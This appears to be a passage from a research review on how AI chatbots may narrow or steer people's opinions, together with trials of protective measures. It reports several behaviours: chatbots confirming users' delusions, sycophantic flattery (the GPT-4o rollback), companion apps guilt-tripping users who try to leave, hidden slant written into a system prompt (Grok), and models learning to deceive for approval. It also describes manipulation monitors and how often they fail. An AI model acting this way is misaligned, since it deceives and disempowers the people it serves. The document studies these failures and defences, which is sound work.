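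Users can also reword their requests, but this has had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so asking for originality partly replaced one consensus with another. Consulting a source outside the models may add more variety. Parikh cites research by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested gave less varied information than a web search.

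### AI agents that follow one another

The models above answered separately. AI agents increasingly see what other agents have chosen, which makes herding possible among the systems that advise people.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab, a famous experiment on people by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006). Visitors to the Music Lab website chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and only some of them saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided those who saw the counts into eight separate "worlds", each with its own running totals, to test whether the same songs would win every time. The same songs did not win every time, and success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts.

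Hashemi and colleagues ran the experiment on 13 models with 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some worlds it also saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in half of those worlds the most recommended songs were listed first.

Every model chose differently when shown the counts. On the study's measure of this change, the models' average score was about nine times the human score when the songs were in random order, and about four times when the popular ones came first. These multiples overstate the difference in behaviour because, for small changes, the measure grows roughly with the square of the shift in songs' shares. A score nine times as high could mean that the shares moved about three times as far.

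Human crowds also tended to recover, with later choices matching the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The models did not consistently recover, though they might have in a longer run. When popular songs came first, the models' average change was close to zero.

More capable models herded less. When popular songs came first, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, departed more than eight times as far as people did. In that condition, three of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were slightly more predictable across worlds than people.

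Hashemi and colleagues have good reasons to treat the comparison with humans as only qualitative. People listened to real bands, sampled as many songs as they liked and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics and had to assess exactly four songs before deciding whether to recommend them. When the researchers let agents assess 12 songs, the herding weakened, though the main patterns remained. The agents in each world were also copies of a single model with different invented backgrounds, while every human crowd was a mixture of people. Measuring how much more the agents herd would require an experiment that gave people and agents the same task.

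Discussion among AI agents can also narrow the range of views. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents debate four contested topics for ten rounds, and compared them with the same agents writing alone. The agents used small open models and started with opinions spread evenly on both sides. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side. But the solo agents also lost 44% of their variety on average, so much of the convergence came from the models drifting back towards their default views rather than from discussion.

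Fadel and colleagues say their findings concern language models, not people. Herding among models could still affect people indirectly. If shopping agents read popularity counts produced by other shopping agents, a chance early lead for one product could determine what all of them recommend. Their customers would then converge on that product because the agents had already herded.

### From similar answers to similar opinions

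AI makes a population's opinions more alike only if people receive similar answers, adopt them, and end up with less varied opinions than they would have had without AI. The studies of models address the first condition and the experiments on persuasion and slanted help address the second, but none of them establishes the third.

AI advice can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. If a slanted writing assistant moves every writer half a point towards its side, the average opinion changes but the writers differ as much as before. The range narrows only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move more than those near it, or if people on opposite sides move towards each other. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people on opposite sides moving towards each other, in decisions people made within minutes of a conversation.

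A direct test would give some people a chatbot for months, keep a similar group without one, and compare how much opinions vary within each group. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues could not make this comparison because everyone in it had a chatbot. Opinion polls from before and after chatbots became popular could not isolate the chatbots' effect either, because news, elections and social media changed over the same years.

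Researchers have measured convergence in particular decisions and in text, but these studies don't show whether AI has made any population's opinions more alike. People unaffected by AI are also becoming harder to find for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write a few answers of their own, but discarded the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

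## Records of real conversations, incidents and expert judgement

Experiments can show how a chatbot could affect people's decisions, but records of ordinary use are needed to find out whether it does so outside a study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of how such use may weaken people's control over their beliefs and actions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

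### What the Claude study measured

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that:

1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. their value judgements are not true to their own values;
3. their actions do not fit their values.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into the view that jobs matter more than wildlife, which she does not really believe. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her comment to the planners, and send one that misstates her position. She would then be acting against her own values, despite knowing what they are and having the facts right.

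This is close to losing agency, but it also covers some cases in which nobody steers anyone. For example, a chatbot's failure to correct a false belief the user already held can count. Losing a skill usually does not count. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. Deferring to an adviser does not count by itself either.

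A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation creates. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential is always there, but it leads to harm only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest.

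| Type of potential | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | The AI backs a questionable belief or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgement | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted action | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

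One Claude model screened out conversations unrelated to the subject, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest. That model then summarised the patterns it found, so researchers could study them without reading people's chats.

### What turned up

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

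The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore low partly because of what people use Claude for. A chatbot that behaved identically but was used mostly to talk about relationships would have a much higher rate.

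In the conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, Claude usually agreed too readily or sounded certain about something nobody could know. It rarely invented things. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and Claude had heard only the user's side. In the worst cases, users described family members or intelligence agencies conspiring against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate, as users took each confirmation as proof and built on it.

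When users asked for moral verdicts, Claude often called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users whether to leave. When they delegated actions to Claude, it typically wrote their messages. Some users had it script a whole courtship, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

In nearly all these patterns, users asked for what they got, whereas the bookshop chatbot had hidden instructions that served a seller. Claude pushed people further in a direction they had already chosen, as the sycophantic chatbot did in the experiments on quarrels. People can still lose control over a decision this way, because they take the answer for a second opinion when it is largely their own opinion restated with more confidence.

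### From potential to harm

The researchers also looked for signs in conversations that harm had already occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of a distorted action in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but people seldom say that they have stopped judging by their own values.

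Some users who came to believe in a conspiracy confronted the supposed conspirators, ended relationships or moved house. Most of them expressed no regret. Users who sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted expressed regret much more often, and some wrote "It wasn't me" afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since many people who regret a message never come back to tell the chatbot. The figures could also be too high, because the rating model had only the transcript. It could not check whether a user's colleagues really were plotting against him, and a user who wrote "this makes so much sense" may have been polite rather than convinced.

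The model's accuracy is hard to judge at such low rates. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. If the model wrongly marked even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

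The researchers wanted the model to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them. It picked out people who called Claude "Master", but it also mistakenly picked out many conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". The initial screening made the opposite mistake, discarding about a tenth of the conversations that should have been kept.

The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how these users would have fared without Claude. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have found just as much encouragement on an internet forum, and people asked friends to write their break-up messages before chatbots existed.

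They also can't show much about other products. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting reality, but this assumes that its model and users resemble Anthropic's. They expect the rates to vary substantially between companies and have published their rating instructions so that others can make the comparison.

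The method is also very poor at detecting slant. A model reading one conversation can recognise a chatbot that tells a man he is a prophet, but it is unlikely to recognise one that recommends the same brand of laptop slightly too often. Each recommendation looks reasonable, and the slant appears only when someone compares thousands of them. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how common hidden slant is.

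### Who was most at risk

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance through an acute crisis or complete isolation, which is about four times the rate of the most common severe risk. The risk of disempowerment and signs of actual harm were both more frequent when users were more vulnerable, more attached to the AI, more reliant on it, or more inclined to treat it as an authority.

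These links are plausible, but the same model rated both factors in each link from the same transcript. It may have rated a conversation that sounded desperate as worse on every scale. The links also don't show which factor came first.

### Users' approval and the training signal

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk were more likely to have a thumbs-up than the average conversation.

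Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values, but that is nearly true by definition, because the main sign of such cases was the user expressing regret. The pattern fits the idea that people reward bad advice until they discover it is bad, and then penalise it.

The feedback does not prove that users liked the risky answers themselves. A thumbs-up covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People may give higher ratings to a chatbot that has helped them through a bad night.

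Training a company's models on ratings like these could still cause trouble, since models in the experiments with simulated users learned to deceive for approval. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers selected 360 invented conversations from a set of 3,600 because they were especially likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among those selected should have fallen as the groups grew if the model tended to score such answers lower, and risen if it tended to score them higher.

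The share hardly changed. The preference model did not reward disempowering answers as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably penalise them, so training on its scores would probably leave the problem about the same.

The definition of a disempowering answer is as debatable as the scoring in HumanAgencyBench. A direct answer to a request for a value judgement counted against the model, but a refusal or a question about the user's own values did not. The AI grader also applied the definition inconsistently, sometimes treating two answers with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". Such random errors would hide a real preference in either direction.

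### Why the rise over time has no established cause

In the feedback data, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. The new models may have contributed to the rise, but they cannot fully explain it, because the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out.

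A change of topics does not fully explain the rise in risk either. People brought more personal matters to Claude as the year went on, but the risk also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. Signs of vulnerability also became more common in the data, which could mean that more vulnerable people were using Claude, that more of them were leaving feedback, or that the same people were disclosing more.

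The rise could occur even without more risky conversations. Suppose that 1,000 people leave feedback in a month and 50 of their conversations, or 5%, are risky. If the next model makes fewer coding mistakes, 300 people who would have complained about a bug leave no feedback. The same 50 conversations are then about 7% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed, and the data cannot separate them. Ordinary conversations would be a better guide than feedback, but Anthropic keeps them for only a limited time.

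### How often politics comes up

A chatbot's political slant can affect only people who discuss politics with it. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) searched 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, or roughly 170,000. Anthropic reported a share of the same order, 5.75%, for politics, policy and social issues in September 2026.

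Zu defines politics broadly, including complaints to government agencies and requests for help with immigration forms, but not role-play or office politics. Most political requests were practical. People wanted information, a draft or a summary far more often than they wanted to argue, and only a small minority stated an opinion.

Practical tasks can still leave people open to political influence. The experiments on hidden slant found their clearest political effects when people were looking up an unfamiliar policy or writing a short essay. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a court ruling does not expect an argument and has no particular reason to look for one.

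Events can change how people talk to chatbots about politics. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. When Americans brought up politics after the call, they were more likely to take a side, and their language was more emotional and more extreme, though they did not bring it up much more often. A sycophantic chatbot would therefore have had more opinions to agree with that week. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change.

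The three collections are not random samples. Nearly three-quarters of the conversations come from WildChat, whose users got access to ChatGPT through a public service and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. People probably ask different questions when they know that strangers may read them. Another collection comes from a site for comparing models, and the smallest consists of chats that users chose to share by link. The newest conversations date from October 2025. Zu classified only what users wrote, so the study measures opportunities for political influence, not whether the answers favored one side.

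### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 user farewells and found a manipulative reply in 37% of cases.

Some replies used guilt, with the companion protesting that the user was already leaving or saying that it existed only for them. Others played on the fear of missing out, for instance by mentioning a selfie the user might like to see before going. In a few, the companion ignored the goodbye or described itself grabbing the user's arm. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

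The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who receive an ordinary goodbye write almost nothing more. People who received the tested replies stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling.

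These farewells are the clearest example of manipulation in a product on the market. Users can see that the companion is begging, so the farewells count as pressure rather than manipulation if manipulation must be hidden, but as manipulation if the definition includes guilt trips. The audit does not establish whether the companies wrote the tactics into the companions' instructions, rewarded them in training, or merely failed to remove what the models had picked up from human writing. It also provides little evidence about general-purpose assistants, whose users mostly leave without saying goodbye.

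### Two failures that users noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's account a week later, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

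Some of OpenAI's own expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the model scored well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. Within days, users began posting examples of absurd praise. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to tone the model down, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

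The other case began on 14 May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed within hours and shared screenshots.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, explained the next day that someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever added it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

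GPT-4o's slant was an unintended result of OpenAI's training, whereas someone at xAI wrote Grok's into an instruction. Ordinary users caught both because the results were ridiculous. If the instruction to Grok had applied only to questions about South Africa, most readers would have had no reason to suspect it. A GPT-4o only a little more flattering than its predecessor might have stayed in use, since the trial users liked even the version that OpenAI withdrew.

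Known incidents are therefore a poor sample of what goes wrong. They show that one employee can slant a widely used chatbot's answers with a few sentences, and that a large company can release a sycophantic model by accident. The explanations for both incidents also come from the companies at fault, which chose what to disclose, although OpenAI did admit that it had overruled its testers, which reflected badly on it.

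### What experts believe

Bengio and colleagues, with advice from more than 100 experts, reviewed the research published up to early 2026. They concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments as effectively as human writing, but found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world.

That is a fair summary of the records above, but it could be true either because manipulation is uncommon or because few people have been in a position to find it. For political persuasion slipped into unrelated chats, the later eight-week field experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since even a deliberate attempt achieved little. For slanted product advice, the second is at least as likely, because an outsider cannot detect it without the company's instructions and logs. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an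 "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The survey covered 24 risks, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. This risk includes people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control, so that they feel disempowered or lose the ability to think for themselves.

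The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The five risks with the highest expected severity included false or misleading information but not loss of agency. The panel gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continue (95% interval 8.9% to 18.1%).

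It is hard to draw a conclusion about AI steering from these figures because the survey split the subject among several risks. Manipulation also appears under fraud, disinformation and dangerous capabilities. The severity scale had columns for deaths, money, rights, democracy and privacy, but none for weakened control over one's own decisions. This may be why overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named the risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity.

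The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consists of AI risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and they may have been the more worried ones. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Reading one another's comments may have corrected some misunderstandings, but it could not make up for the lack of data.

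The experts' written comments are more useful than their numbers because others can check the reasoning. One expert estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe from lost agency, or 5% with precautions, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address a gradual loss of control. The same expert held users primarily responsible and thought that protection would depend on their knowledge of AI and their critical thinking. Another put the main responsibility on developers, who set the defaults before anyone uses a system. The panel as a whole also held developers primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. Some experimental evidence supports this view. People whom researchers had warned about a slanted writing assistant were influenced just as much as people who had not been warned.

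## Tests of measures that protect users

Warnings did not help people who wrote with a biased assistant, but some other protections have worked better. Researchers have tried changing what users see on the screen, what they know beforehand, how many AI systems they consult, and how developers train the model. In several trials, these measures cut the AI's influence by half or more, at least for one session.

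### Labels and disclosures

The simplest measure is a label saying that an AI wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw it believed it. Few people hold firm views on these policies, so the label had a good chance of affecting how much the messages persuaded them.

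The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to an AI. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of political messages do not necessarily match the messages' effect.

An AI label on a chatbot also gives people information they already have. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot. It argued for one of 60 policies and was instructed to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every group said they had talked to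 an AI. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not end it early.

They also thought worse of the campaign and favoured stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason not to volunteer this information. A campaign that did disclose its instructions could misstate them, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be auditable. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment suggest that a partial disclosure may not be enough.

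### Live warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests DISARM, an interface that reports on a chatbot's tactics during the conversation. In the study, 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on an everyday topic they were unsure about. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM.

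After the agent's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. It then mostly stayed in the background. A small tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might influence the reader and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far. The designers had dropped a more detailed side panel because people in an early trial found it overwhelming.

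People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the harmful view on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. Allowing for differences between topics, the reduction was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

DISARM users also trusted the agent's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, but by less. They confronted the agent about its motives in under 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they carried on without any sign of resistance.

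DISARM may work where a plain label fails because it reveals the agent's aim, which people cannot see. It also points to a particular phrase, so a user can discount that phrase and still consider the rest of the reply. But the experiment tested all the parts of DISARM together, so the opening notice alone may account for much of the effect. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulative may also be reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

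The more serious limitation is that DISARM did not have to detect the tactics and incentives it tagged. The agent wrote them down in a plan before each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan, which a real manipulator would not supply. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human annotators hardly more often than expected by chance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

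The researchers did not test DISARM on an honest assistant, so the results do not show whether false alarms would make people distrust good advice. Trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, but by then the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation. The study therefore cannot separate the interface's effect on general trust from the effect of telling them.

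A working detector gives some idea of how common false alarms could be. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. In 10 of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, such as flattering the user or favouring one hotel. A separate model read each exchange, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected a problem.

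People who could dismiss these warnings followed the chatbot's suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 72% for people who got no warnings. The more expensive, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot favoured was chosen by 13% of those who got warnings and 50% of those who got none. Each group had only 30 people. The rate of following suggestions also counts every refusal as a success, even though some of the suggestions may have been sensible.

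For each person in the group with dismissable warnings, the detector missed about one of the ten planned dark patterns and raised about four alarms over the 18 replies that were meant to be harmless. Human reviewers found a dark pattern in only 2% of such replies, so most of those alarms were false. About one in three of all alarms was therefore false, even though the chatbot used dark patterns in more than a third of its replies.

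If the chatbot manipulated users less often, most of the detector's warnings would be wrong. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative and the detector's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 replies, it would flag about 9 manipulative replies and 224 harmless ones, so 96% of its warnings would be false. Users would either learn to ignore the warnings or start doubting good advice.

It is also unclear who would run such a monitor. The company behind a chatbot has the instructions and logs needed for accurate warnings, but little reason to issue them if the hidden aim is its own. An outside group would have better incentives, but it would have to guess the aim from the text and read people's private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model so that a later version might run on the user's device, but theirs ran on the researchers' server. Any monitor that reads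 one conversation at a time will also tend to miss slant, as the Claude study's method did.

### Warnings, lessons and time to think

A simpler measure is to prepare users before the conversation starts. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice saying that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Those who had first read the notice changed their views 48% less than those who had not (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

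The size of the reduction depends on how the results are combined. When they are averaged in points instead of percentages, the notice reduced the change by 2.06 points. The average change without the notice was 8.42 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. This fraction is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Some of the 8.42 points may also not be persuasion. The AI usually argued against people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. If this explains part of the change, the notice removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

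The notice probably worked better than the warnings in the writing experiments because someone discussing politics can treat the AI's claims as one side of an argument, whereas a writer encounters the AI's bias while still working out what to say.

The notice had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100 (95% interval for the change, −2.35 to 0.69). This eases the concern that the notice would make people distrust AI in general. But the AI in the study always argued for one side, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the notice would also make people resist an AI that was correcting a false belief.

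A longer lesson might teach people to tell the difference. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, designed a game called LLMimic in which the player acts as a language model going through training, from predicting the next word to choosing answers people prefer. They had 274 Americans either play it or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended hotels while featuring some.

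The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video group's, with an interval from 4% to 65%. If half of the video group had been persuaded, 42% lower odds would mean that about 37% of the players were. The persuasion rate was lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game may have made people more resistant in general. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the AI that had no good reason to ask. This pattern is consistent with better judgement, but the groups were too small to establish it.

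Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think, for instance by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which requiring people to consider why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than standard explanations of its advice did. The measures that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

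Forcing people to think does not always help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric risk assessments in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In their own experiment, people who had to type a response to each warning before continuing followed the chatbot's steer 63% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warnings or with dismissible ones. Typing the responses may have become a chore because several of the warnings were false alarms.

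People whose only protection was a briefing on dark patterns, read beforehand, followed the steer about 60% of the time, compared with 72% for people with no protection. The difference was not reliable, but with 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

All these trials of notices, lessons and live warnings measured the effect in the same session, so they cannot show whether people are still more careful days later. Permanent warnings have a different problem, because computer security research, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite, has found that people stop noticing repeated alerts. Changing the alerts' appearance slows this down.

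### Asking several AI systems

Users can also get a second or third opinion. The classic argument for this is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If advisers make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of advisers grows. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five.

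Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how much of this benefit people get. They had 260 people each make 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person wanted a second date. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

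With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy did not reliably improve on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but this evidently did not stop people from giving in to a unanimous panel. When all three advisers agreed, people usually followed them, whether the advisers were right or wrong. On the income task, when all three contradicted a participant's correct answer, the participant kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser sided with the participant. Participants corrected a mistake 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, compared with 46% when the panel was divided.

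It often makes sense to give in. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what a user can infer from the votes alone. If the advisers make independent mistakes and are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin in votes, m:

chance that the majority is right = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^m]

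For advisers who are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Vote | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 or 3–2 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 3 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% |

A majority of one vote therefore provides exactly as much evidence as a single adviser's answer, however large the panel. Participants' own first answers were right about 64% of the time, so even a narrow majority should have helped them a little. Their accuracy improved after a 2–1 vote but not after a 3–2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that wide disagreement confused people.

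Larger panels disagree more often. Sasahara and colleagues call a split visible if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than one in 100,000 questions, yet the user sees a visible split 61% of the time.

As a panel grows, such splits eventually become more common than correct majorities if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time. This happens starting at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of avoiding a visible split by roughly p, where p is the chance that each adviser is right. The two factors are equal when p is 0.8, and below that the chance of avoiding a split shrinks faster. Someone who treated every split as a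 failure of the panel would therefore reject many correct answers. Few people consult 14 chatbots, but companies can build products that do so automatically, and they then have to decide whether to show users the votes.

All these calculations assume that advisers make mistakes independently. If so, three advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on only 2.7% of yes-or-no questions. Chatbots share errors, so they are all wrong more often than that.

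In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the advisers were simple statistical models with varied predictions, and GPT-4o only wrote up the models' reasons. Asking three popular chatbots may therefore help less than the experiment suggests. A second chatbot is most useful against a slant that one company has introduced, such as an instruction to promote sponsored books.

### Training the model

Users would need fewer defences if developers could train models not to steer people. To do this, developers must first define the behaviour they want precisely enough to score it.

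In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and used the scores to decide what to try next. The failures included sycophancy, defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and deception, defined as saying something under pressure that the model knows is false.

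The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

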